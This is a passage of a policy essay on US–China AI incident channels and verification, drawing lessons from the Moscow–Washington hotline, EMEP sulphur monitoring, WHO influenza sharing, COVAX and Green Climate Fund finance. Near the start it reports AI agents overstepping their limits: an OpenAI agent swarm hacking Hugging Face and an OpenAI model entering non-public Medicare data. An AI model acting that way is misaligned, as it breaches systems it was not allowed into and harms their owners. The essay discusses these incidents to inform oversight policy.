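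The AI talks also depend heavily on trade relations. China's commerce ministry said the September session took place under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This gives officials regular occasions to meet, and both sides want the trade talks to continue, but a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks too. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, the former American diplomat Kimmel recalls that unrelated disputes derailed some earlier talks, while others turned into exchanges of grievances.

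### From threshold to reply

In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such a swarm broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese analysts would see an attack from American servers. An incident channel should let Washington tell them quickly that nobody ordered the attack.

OpenAI would first have to notice the problem and tell the US government. Officials would then decide whether it passed the agreed threshold. The threshold could be a level of damage, such as a loss of power, but damage often becomes clear only after several hours. Using a type of event instead, such as an agent acting outside its operator's control in another country's network, would produce earlier warnings but more false alarms.

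The message could be short. It would say when the incident began, which systems the agents had reached, whether they were still active and what the company was doing to stop them. It could include the internet addresses the agents were using, so that Chinese engineers could block them. It should leave out the method of entry if other systems have the same weakness.

China would then confirm receipt, name a contact, check its networks and report what it found. Ideally it would also delay any retaliation while the facts were unclear. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds a joint review afterwards and calls for the two governments to agree on definitions beforehand.

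A government might say nothing to protect one of its own companies. If officials learned of an incident in the other country through spying, a warning might reveal the source. They might also not know enough to give a warning. Delays happen even between allies. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

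The recipient also has good reason to doubt a warning, because "it was an accident" is exactly what an attacker would say. Some invented numbers show how much the content matters. Suppose that Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They think Washington would send a message in 80% of accidents and in 40% of deliberate attacks, as cover. After receiving one, they should put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 18%:

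(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.18

A message that the recipient can check is far more useful than a reassurance. Suppose the message includes addresses and shutdown commands that Chinese engineers can try at once. An attacker would rarely give those away, so the 40% might fall to 5%, and the chance of a deliberate attack would drop to about 3%.

Having a channel also creates a danger. With the same numbers, if no message comes, the estimated chance of a deliberate attack rises from 30% to about 56%, because the officials would have expected to hear about an accident. A government that is slow because its agencies are arguing could look guilty.

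The current plan's weakest point is the role of companies. Lim and Kok say the plan lacks private-sector involvement, and if developers have no duty to report, officials may have nothing to pass on. Earlier lines of communication between the two countries also have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

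### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The United States had more success with the Soviet Union. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long settlement offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to create a direct communications link, which opened on 30 August.

The link used teleprinters because a written message is less likely to be misunderstood than a spoken one and gives its reader time to think. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. The operators encrypted messages with random keys on paper tape and used each key only once, so neither country had to reveal its secret codes to the other. They also exchanged test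 messages every hour. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking.

The hotline had its first serious use in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers launched aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The Soviet navy was following the American fleet closely, so Moscow had some means of checking his claim.

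Leaders can still deceive each other over a direct link. When Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, he considered Leonid Brezhnev's reply untruthful. But the hotline outlasted the administration of every American president who used it, and the Soviet Union. Because each side kept its own terminal and staff, either could have stopped sharing information with very little difficulty.

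The private line between the two governments lasted because neither could leave and still benefit from it. In the membership condition, this means R is zero. The contribution is also tiny, so even a modest benefit is enough to keep both governments in. A US–China incident channel would have the same advantage.

An important weakness of the comparison is that the two leaders controlled the weapons they were worried about and could recognise an emergency, whereas an AI incident may begin inside a company that has not told its government. A closer model is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of accidents that might lead to a nuclear detonation. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres to exchange notifications in standard formats. Because presidents cannot personally assess every rogue AI agent, officials responsible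 for AI would need a similar arrangement.

### Measuring sulphur across the Iron Curtain

The hotline carried occasional messages, while the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP) had to keep the two Cold War blocs exchanging air pollution data all year round.

In the late 1960s Swedish scientists argued that sulphur from other countries was turning Scandinavian lakes acidic. Western governments confirmed in a joint study that sulphur could travel very long distances, but the study did not include the Eastern bloc. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, which had members from both blocs, launched EMEP in 1977 to extend the work to the East.

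Countries ran their own monitoring stations and sampled air and rain using common methods. A centre in Norway checked the quality of their measurements. Two more centres, in Oslo and Moscow, combined emissions estimates with weather records to calculate how much of the sulphur that fell on each country came from each of the others. Having one of these centres in each bloc made it harder for either side to dismiss the results as the other's propaganda.

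EMEP began without reliable funding. The UN Environment Programme and voluntary contributions paid for much of the central work, and the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which negotiators built partly around EMEP, did not make the funding reliable. Governments therefore signed a protocol in 1984 that required European members to pay yearly assessed contributions to the centres, and it took effect in 1988. The stations remained national, so EMEP became an information exchange with a small pooled fund for its centres.

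The shared measurements probably played only a small part in the first binding limits. In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol to cut sulphur by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign. The 30% was a round number that owed little to EMEP's calculations, and several countries had already planned such cuts. West Germany had dropped its opposition in 1982, mainly because damage to its own forests had alarmed voters. George Downs and his colleagues would probably call this a shallow agreement.

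EMEP did make one compromise possible. The protocol let a country reduce either its total emissions or the sulphur that crossed its borders, and nobody could have checked cross-border flows without shared data and models. The Soviet Union wanted the second option, which allowed it to concentrate on plants in the west of the country.

Measurement more clearly shaped the next sulphur protocol, in 1994. Negotiators gave each country a different limit, based on EMEP's work on where sulphur travelled and estimates of how much acid each area's soils and lakes could tolerate. It took 17 years for measurement to shape binding limits, and the Cold War had ended by then. The measurements helped governments that already wanted cuts divide them up, but did much less to make governments want cuts.

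AI is harder to monitor in this way because a model's abilities may not be visible abroad at all, whereas acid rain and radiation cross borders. Information about AI could also help a rival build better models, which sulphur data did not do for power stations, and AI changes faster than the chemistry of acid rain, which stayed the same for decades.

### What verification could add

Governments that cannot observe a rival's AI work from outside need another way to check its claims. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. Its twelve authors, who include researchers from both countries and elsewhere, also discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

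The agreement on military decisions shows why the first step matters. "Humans should always be involved" is an aim, and an outsider cannot tell whether a commander considered a machine's recommendation or merely pressed a button. By contrast, a claim that a training run used no more than a stated amount of compute is either true or false.

Three methods could contribute to verification. Inspectors or auditors could examine a data centre's records. A developer could prove mathematically that it followed a stated procedure, without revealing the model. Chips or networking equipment could record how much work they had done, provided that both sides trusted the equipment.

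Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a flaw in jointly developed verification software and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Rival states can usefully help with this search, since each has a strong motive to check the other's code.

Verification could also make incident warnings more believable. A developer could keep tamper-resistant logs of what its agents did, and its government could release the relevant part after an accident. But Shih and colleagues caution that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, so the first version of the channel will probably have to work without them.

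### Is sharing with a rival naive?

Critics have good reason to be suspicious. If the American accusations about distillation are right, Chinese companies took what they could from American models while their government was preparing for talks. Because the Chinese government controls its press, it may also find it easier to hide an accident than the American government would, so the United States could end up disclosing more. Lim and Kok quote a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Americans and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI. Anyone who agrees will be very cautious about giving China anything useful.

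Some critics of loose cooperation want stricter agreements. The former Biden official Chris McGuire argues that talks should aim to limit China's AI development, along with modest limits on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* disputes this approach. China would be hard to persuade, since it has objected to measures that might stop it catching up. Kimmel notes that Chinese state media already accuse Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

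Supporters reply that the talks are a source of intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably expect to learn about the United States in return, so this argument works best if each side thinks it will learn more than the other.

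A stronger reply is that the danger depends on what the two sides share. The suspicion is well founded for unpublished methods of getting better performance from a model. It is much weaker for incident warnings, which give a rival little it could build with and may prevent retaliation against Americans. Bessent similarly defended the agreement on military decisions, saying it had nothing to do with competition.

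The United States made this distinction with a more dangerous technology. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. Sharing the designs made the Soviet arsenal safer, which also protected Americans, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would probably have been aimed at them.

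## Pandemic preparedness: exchanging samples and pooling vaccines

The United States and the Soviet Union also exchanged influenza viruses during the Cold War, through a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has coordinated since 1952. Pooling is more recent in public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments turned to a scheme called COVAX, which bought vaccines for rich and poor countries together.

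### From a swab to a vaccine

The influenza virus changes constantly, so last year's vaccine may not protect against this year's virus. Manufacturers need to know months ahead which strains are likely to spread, and no country can learn this from its own patients alone.

Clinics take swabs from patients with a cough and fever and send them to a National Influenza Centre, a laboratory that the WHO recognises but does not run. Staff there test the swabs, identify the type of virus and report the results to FluNet, a WHO database. They send a selection of viruses, including any they cannot identify, to one of seven WHO Collaborating Centres. Scientists at these larger laboratories sequence each virus's genes and check whether antibodies against the current vaccine strain still bind to the virus. If they bind poorly, the vaccine probably needs a new strain.

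The WHO's experts compare the results and recommend strains twice a year, once for the northern winter and once for the southern. Specialised laboratories then give companies versions of those viruses that grow well in production. Four more laboratories prepare the reference materials that regulators need to check the strength of each vaccine.

WHO's *70 years of GISRS* (2022), a history of the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, reports 148 national centres in 124 member states. These centres send about 20,000 virus samples a year to the Collaborating Centres. Between 2014 and 2019 the network tested an average of 3.4 million specimens a year, so fewer than one in a hundred led to a shipment abroad, and the system depends on local staff choosing the right ones to send.

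Each government pays for its own laboratory and can stop sending samples at any time, so the network is a form of information sharing, even though it involves shipping frozen samples.

### Why the exchange outlasted the Cold War

In 1947 the American armed forces found that their influenza vaccine gave no significant protection, because the virus had changed. This strengthened the case for monitoring the virus worldwide, according to *65 years of influenza surveillance by a World Health Organization‐coordinated global network* (Ziegler, Mamahit and Cox, 2018). Of the 25 countries that could report data when the network began, 21 were in the Americas or the WHO's European region.

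The network soon proved useful. In May 1957 the centre in Singapore reported a virus unlike any in circulation, and the network sent out freeze-dried samples so that other laboratories could make tests and vaccines. In July 1968 Hong Kong's laboratory isolated another new virus within two weeks of the first recorded case there and sent it to London. The WHO warned of its possible spread on 16 August. The Soviet Union received a sample and regularly exchanged information with the United States, the same year Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Despite the early warning, American companies delivered their first million doses only in November, too late to help much.

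Although the exchange had kept both superpowers, it did not include mainland China, where the 1968 pandemic probably began. Mainland China did not take part in the WHO until 1972, and the first public sign of the 1968 outbreak there came from a Hong Kong newspaper.

The WHO was a useful meeting place for other virus research too. *Arbovirology and Cold War Collaborations*, a history of the tick-borne encephalitis vaccine, describes how the WHO helped turn exchanges between pairs of countries into wider scientific cooperation. It records that a 1960 WHO study group included virologists from Moscow and Bratislava, although Western scholars dominated the group.

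Several things probably kept the influenza exchange going. It cost each government little, and relative gains hardly mattered, because a better vaccine did not make a rival more powerful. A country that sent its viruses also made the next vaccine more likely to match the strains infecting its own people. WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) adds that the title of Collaborating Centre helps laboratories secure funding at home, which gives their directors a reason to defend the work when ministers change.

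In the early decades, the countries that supplied most of the viruses also used most of the vaccine. By the 2000s the most worrying viruses were coming from Asian countries that could expect very little vaccine in a pandemic.

### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Indonesia was among the countries it hit hardest. In late 2006, the Indonesian government stopped sending samples to the WHO, and it continued to withhold them for most of 2007.

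An Australian company reportedly triggered the dispute by developing a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had supplied. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, adds that the WHO had acknowledged patent applications, filed without the supplying countries' consent, on modified versions of shared viruses. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave viruses away and companies in rich countries turned them into products that the suppliers could not afford.

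Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 viruses broke no clear rule. The virus-sharing network did not rest on a treaty, and the International Health Regulations then in force did not cover influenza. A revised version, which took effect in June 2007, required governments to give the WHO "public health information", but it was unclear whether this included viruses. The American delegation insisted that withholding viruses would violate the revised rules. Indonesia appealed to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over genetic resources in their territory. Fidler considers the convention a poor fit because it protects plants and animals that people have tended, whereas Indonesia was trying to get rid of H5N1.

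The tactic got results, whatever the legal merits. The United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, with vaccine production and a stockpile. In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, ordered work on fairer access to vaccines. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* reports that Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, though the main disagreement remained unresolved.

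Indonesia had leverage because nobody else could supply the strains circulating there. In 2016, Brazil's laws on genetic resources delayed access to Zika virus samples. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* explains that Brazil's terms stopped mattering once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could easily collect it themselves.

### The bargain of 2011

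The World Health Assembly adopted WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* on 24 May 2011, after four years of talks. The framework covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, but not seasonal ones, and sets out what each party gives.

| Party | Contribution | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | Send samples quickly to the network | Viruses from all cases, as far as feasible |
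| **Network laboratories** | Refrain from seeking patents on the samples | All samples exchanged under the framework |
| **Vaccine and antiviral makers that receive samples** | Choose at least two of six commitments, such as donating vaccine, reserving it at an affordable price or licensing technology | Usually 10% of pandemic vaccine output for a donation or reservation, negotiable between 5% and 20% |
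| **Companies that use the network** | Pay the WHO every year | Together, half of the network's running costs |

The network cost about $56.5 million to run in 2010, so the companies' half came to roughly $28 million. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) gives the same figure for 2024, so inflation has reduced its real value. Most of the money pays for laboratories and planning in countries where these are weak. The framework also called for a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million for the first affected countries and 100 million for developing countries once a pandemic began.

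Under the framework, governments "should" share their viruses but are not required to, while the WHO's supply contracts with companies are legally binding. The framework therefore combines voluntary information sharing by states with a small pooled fund and enforceable promises from private firms. The companies' payments do not pass through any parliament's budget, so an election cannot directly stop them.

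By 2026 the WHO had collected $350 million and signed more than 100 contracts, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. If manufacturers made, hypothetically, five billion doses in the first year, the WHO would have about 550 million to distribute. It would receive them as they came off the production line, whereas in 2009 most poor countries had to wait until rich ones had been served.

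Governments seem to share virus samples under these terms. In 2020 and 2021, 17 countries reported human infections with animal influenza, and 15 shared the viruses. The other two had no material left to send. But the supply contracts have never been tested in a pandemic, and they bind only companies, so a government could still stop a shipment at the border.

The framework also has a gap, because it attaches obligations to physical samples and left the handling of genetic sequences for later discussion. A company that can design a vaccine from a published sequence may not need the sample, and so may have no obligations under the framework.

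### COVAX and the limits of pooled money

COVAX began in 2020, led by the WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research. Richer countries could pay in advance for enough doses to cover 10% to 50% of their people, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. Gavi would use the combined money to order from many manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Participants would receive doses at the same pace until each had enough for a fifth of its population.

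The pool was excellent insurance for a country that could afford only one order. Suppose each candidate vaccine has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others. A government that backs one has a 20% chance of getting a working vaccine, while a pool that backs nine has an 87% chance (1 − 0.8⁹). But a government rich enough to back seven by itself has a 79% chance without having to share the doses.

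Rich governments accordingly ordered vaccines for themselves. By the end of 2020, Britain had orders with seven developers. Several countries ordered enough for their populations several times over, and some also paid into COVAX as a reserve. The first Trump administration refused to join COVAX. The United States joined under President Biden and pledged $4 billion. The change of government helped, but by then the early doses had gone to others.

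Export controls did further damage. COVAX had counted on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine, as its main early supplier. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back nearly all exports, and shipments to COVAX resumed only in November. The European Union required exporters to get permission, and Italy used this rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. American priority contracts kept most early American production at home without a formal ban.

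COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until mid-January 2022. Many of those doses were donations that rich countries no longer needed. Some were so close to expiring that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million in December 2021 alone. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, two years after its target date, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 economies.

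COVAX's defenders point out that it supplied about three quarters of the COVID-19 vaccines that low-income countries received. Gavi estimates that COVAX prevented 2.7 million deaths in the poorer economies. Gavi ran the purchasing, so it has an interest in a high figure, and some of those countries might eventually have found doses elsewhere, but the benefit was clearly very large. The delay also led to deaths. Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccination would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had vaccinated a fifth of its people by the end of 2021.

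Critics say COVAX's founders should have foreseen that rich countries would buy first. The National Academies' *Influenza Vaccine Access and Financing* (2022) doubts that a shrewder design would have improved access much while vaccine was short. Planning openly for national hoarding might even have made it look legitimate. That is a fair defence of the people who ran COVAX, but it also means that pooled money could not solve the central problem, because governments controlled the factories and the ports. COVAX would have been in a much stronger position with production sites in several countries, or with contracts that put its orders ahead of later ones and promises from host governments to respect those contracts.

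### A treaty that is waiting for its annex

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Governments left the hardest subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), to an annex, and the treaty opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

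The exchange resembles the one for influenza, but with firmer duties. Under WHO's *Draft PABS Annex text* (2026), each party "shall" share samples of a dangerous pathogen after identifying it and initially assessing the risk. Munoz Tellez (2025) of the South Centre, a research body for developing countries, explains that manufacturers in the system would have to donate at least 10% of their vaccines, treatments and tests to the WHO in a pandemic emergency. A proposal published by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, would add options to buy more at an affordable price, up to a total of 20%.

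In May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two models that African countries and the European Union proposed in July. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, recognised databases for genetic sequences and binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, who may pass them on, and when a company starts to owe something in return. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, leaving the WHO to negotiate the rest with each company. Complete contracts would give poor countries more certainty before they share samples or data.

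The September round was friendly but reached no consensus, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network. Negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover and whether to leave out influenza, which has its own framework. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that, after a further round in November, governments repeated that they would finish the negotiations by May 2027. The World Health Assembly is also due to elect a new director-general that month.

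Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that withholding samples gives unreliable leverage, because a company can often get the pathogen elsewhere and it may be impractical to prove which sample led to which product. He adds that restrictions slow research that everyone needs. He proposes that governments instead impose the duty to share vaccines when they authorise and buy a product, a step manufacturers cannot avoid. The Zika case supports his argument. However, the markets that matter most to manufacturers are mainly in rich countries, which would have to use their power on behalf of poorer ones.

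### Money, and the American exit

Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to improve laboratories, surveillance and staffing in poorer countries. Recipient governments have as many votes on its board as donor governments. The fund started with about $2 billion and awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding, so the initial $2 billion would have covered about ten weeks of the gap.

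All of this money comes from voluntary contributions. In 2024, months before leaving office, the Biden administration pledged up to $667 million more, so payment depended on its successor. Even money that Congress has approved may not be paid. CIDRAP's *Quick takes*, from a University of Minnesota research centre, reports a dispute over $600 million that Congress had set aside for Gavi.

The WHO depends on assessed and voluntary contributions. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave, and the exit took effect a year later. The United States had been the largest donor, providing nearly a fifth of the WHO's income. It left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. A 1948 resolution of Congress had made payment a condition of leaving, but nobody could enforce it.

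The other members cut the WHO's 2026–27 budget to $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than the organisation had proposed, and agreed to raise assessed contributions by 20%. In November 2025 the WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff, more than 2,000 posts, by mid-2026.

The influenza exchange fared better. In January 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, told its staff to stop working with the WHO immediately. A month later its scientists joined the WHO's vaccine meeting online. In April 2026, after the American withdrawal had taken effect, the WHO still listed Collaborating Centres in the United States, Russia and China. The listing does not show how many viruses the American laboratories were still sending. But the network kept recommending viruses for flu vaccines, and CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern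 hemisphere flu shots* reports one such recommendation.

The United States has a strong practical reason to keep some contact with the WHO. American regulators use the WHO's choice of strains to guide their own, as the campaign group Public Citizen points out. They can read the recommendation without belonging to the WHO, so under the membership model, leaving did little harm here. But if American laboratories sent fewer viruses, the recommendation would rest on weaker evidence about the strains that Americans catch.

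### What would an AI developer get in return?

Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples shows that an exchange can fail when suppliers see no benefit to themselves. The supplier of information about an AI model is usually a rich company that already owns the product, so it does not need a promise of access in return. It may worry more about leaks, bad publicity and a delayed launch.

Governments could therefore offer developers help with testing in return. Government testers can find flaws that a developer has missed, and a good result from a respected institute may reassure customers. Governments could also accept one another's tests. If nine institutes each wanted two weeks of a developer's engineers before a launch, one joint test that all of them accepted could save sixteen weeks of staff time, which is probably worth more to the developer than money.

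A bargain over access to frontier models has to satisfy the developer's government as well as the developer. The Indonesian government both controlled the samples and decided whether to share them, whereas an AI developer may be willing to grant pre-release access while its government objects, as happened to Britain in September 2026. A lasting bargain would need to give Washington something too, such as immediate notice of any weakness that British testers find in American systems.

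AI companies also keep more control over what they share than countries supplying virus samples did. Once Indonesia had sent a virus abroad, other laboratories could copy it, and Indonesia had nothing left to bargain with. A company that lets an institute test a model on the company's own servers can end that access the same day. The company risks less by sharing than Indonesia did, so it may ask for less in return, but the institute cannot rely on keeping its access.

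Love's proposal offers governments another source of leverage. They could make testing a condition of selling a model, as they do with vaccines. Companies might accept this condition to sell in a large market such as the European Union, but would not for a single middle power. The condition would not apply to a model that a company does not sell abroad, whether by choice or because of an American export order.

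Open-weight models can give testers an alternative to closed models, as Puerto Rico gave researchers an alternative source of Zika samples. However, they lag closed models by some months, and testers get them no earlier than the public does.

Poorer states do have some things that AI developers and testing institutes need. One is the language skill that smaller members brought to the Network's joint tests. Another is evidence. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital or a ministry, the victim's computers hold the best records of how it got in. Sharing those records helps the developer improve its product and helps other countries protect themselves. A government that shares them could reasonably ask to receive the fix first, along with help restoring its systems and early access to the results of any investigation. If it gets nothing in return, it has the same reason Indonesia had to withhold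 the next set of records.

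## Common funds: climate finance and AI safety grants

Governments can also ask for money in return for their cooperation, as developing countries have done in environmental negotiations since the 1980s. Richer countries have responded by setting up common funds. The best known is the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects such as solar power and flood protection in poorer countries. The United States made the largest pledge in the fund's first round and has since stopped paying twice, each time under a new president. The fund's accounts therefore show how a change of government in a donor country affects its finances.

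### From a pledge to a project

The Green Climate Fund collects money in rounds of about four years. Preparing the 2024–2027 round took more than a year. According to the Green Climate Fund's *GCF-2*, the board opened the process in July 2022 and held two consultations before governments announced their pledges at a conference in Bonn in 2023.

A pledge is only an announcement. The donor next signs a contribution agreement with the fund and the World Bank, which holds the money as trustee. The donor's parliament must approve the spending, usually in an annual budget, and its finance ministry then pays in instalments. Instead of cash, some governments deposit promissory notes, which are written promises to pay when the fund asks. The fund's board decides which projects to support. Half of its 24 members come from richer countries and half from poorer ones. The fund releases the money for each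 approved project in stages as the work proceeds.

| Step | Who acts | What a new donor government can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledge** | A head of government or minister | Cancel it |
| **Contribution agreement** | The donor, the fund and the World Bank | Refuse to sign, or sign for less |
| **Budget approval** | The donor's parliament | Leave the money out of its budget request |
| **Payment** | The donor's finance ministry | Delay or withhold instalments |
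| **Project approval** | The fund's board | Object, if it has a seat |
| **Disbursement** | The fund | Almost nothing |

A new government therefore has four chances to stop the money before the fund receives it, and very few afterwards. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) shows how much could still be stopped as of 31 July 2026. Donors had pledged about $10.5 billion for the current round and signed agreements for $10.0 billion, but had paid only $5.5 billion, including promissory notes. Italy, for example, had signed an agreement for €300 million but had not yet paid any of it.

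Some pledges are loans rather than grants. The largest unsigned pledge was a French loan of €415 million, which the fund would have to repay. The fund valued this loan as equivalent to a grant of about $109 million.

### American money from 2014 to 2026

President Obama pledged $3 billion over four years to the Green Climate Fund in November 2014. His administration paid $500 million in March 2016 and another $500 million on 17 January 2017, three days before he left office (Congressional Research Service, 2017). It took the money from a general State Department account, so Congress did not have to approve money specifically for the fund. The next administration did not have to use the account that way, and President Trump's first full budget request, in May 2017, included nothing for the fund (Congressional Research Service, *The Green Climate Fund (GCF)*).

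| Date | What the United States did | Total pledged | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2014** | Obama pledged $3 billion | $3bn | 0 |
| **March 2016** | Obama's administration paid $500 million | $3bn | $0.5bn |
| **January 2017** | It paid another $500 million | $3bn | $1bn |
| **2017–2020** | Trump's administration paid nothing | $3bn | $1bn |
| **2023** | Biden's administration paid $1 billion | $3bn | $2bn |
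| **December 2023** | It pledged a further $3 billion | $6bn | $2bn |
| **Early 2025** | Trump's administration cancelled the unpaid $4 billion | $2bn | $2bn |
| **January 2026** | It withdrew from the fund and gave up its board seat | $2bn | $2bn |

The United States has paid the Green Climate Fund a third of what its presidents promised, all of it under Democrats. The fund confirmed to the development news service Devex that the remaining $4 billion had been cancelled (*Trump reneges on $4B in Green Climate Fund financing*). Its accounts now list the American pledge as $2 billion, the amount it received, so the latest table alone would suggest that the United States paid in full.

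Other donors more than covered the first loss. The United States pledged nothing in the next round, for 2020–2023, but Britain, Germany and Sweden doubled their previous pledges in their own currencies, and Norway more than doubled its pledge. The total came to $9.9 billion, compared with $9.3 billion in the first round, which included American money. Australia followed a similar pattern to the United States on a smaller scale. It contributed to the first round, gave nothing to the second under a conservative government and returned with a smaller sum under Labor.

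The second loss also did less harm than its size suggests. *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026), from the American environmental group NRDC, says the United States had never signed agreements for the full value of its pledges, so the fund had not counted on the money. In 2025, the year of the cancellation, the Green Climate Fund and four smaller UN climate funds approved a record $3.9 billion for projects, about $3.4 billion of it from the Green Climate Fund. NRDC cautions that approvals usually peak after a round of pledges and fall as the money runs low, so the 2025 record does not prove that the fund can do without the United States.

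The board has since agreed to hold smaller reserves against losses on loans and guarantees, which should free $4.3 billion over two years, slightly more than the United States cancelled. The fund can do this only once, and it will have less protection if projects fail.

The United States' formal withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund in January 2026 changed little, because US funding had already stopped. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026) linked the withdrawal to the American decision to leave the UN climate convention. The fund said other countries would fill the vacant US seat under its normal procedures.

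### The British cut

A smaller cut by Britain caused more trouble. *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the British government told the fund it would honour only half of its latest pledge of £1.6 billion ($2 billion). Britain had signed its contribution agreement in December 2024, so the fund had planned to spend the money, and NRDC says the cut upended the fund's budgeting.

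By the end of July Britain had paid £655 million. If it pays half the original sum, the fund can expect only about £156 million more from it in this round, which runs to the end of 2027. The GCF Observer Network's *Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026), a statement by civil society groups that follow the board, called the breach unprecedented and said that none of the fund's policies covers a donor that fails to honour a signed agreement.

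A change of government does not explain the cut. A Conservative government made the pledge in 2023, but Labour signed the agreement and then halved the contribution 17 months later, while cutting its aid budget. The fund relied on the money because of the agreement, which did not guarantee payment. In a sense, the American pledges were safer for the fund, because it had learned not to rely on them.

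Voluntary funds can also keep a donor government that has abandoned most similar funds. In November 2025 the Trump administration pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge* reports that the fund still fell well short of its $18 billion target because other leading donors gave less. The administration objected more to the climate fund's purpose than to pooling money, which fits the evidence that governments leave organisations when their preferences diverge from those of other members.

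### The 100-billion-dollar goal

The Green Climate Fund supplies only a small part of climate finance. In Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, and governments later extended the goal to 2025. The total could include grants, loans and private investment that public money attracted.

Developed countries provided and mobilised about $83 billion in climate finance in 2020 and $90 billion in 2021, missing the $100 billion goal both years. They passed it in 2022 with $115.9 billion. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

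No country had an agreed share of the $100 billion. When the total fell short, each government could blame the others, and campaigners had to work out which countries had paid too little. The goal probably still put some pressure on donors, since they had to explain the shortfall at every annual climate conference.

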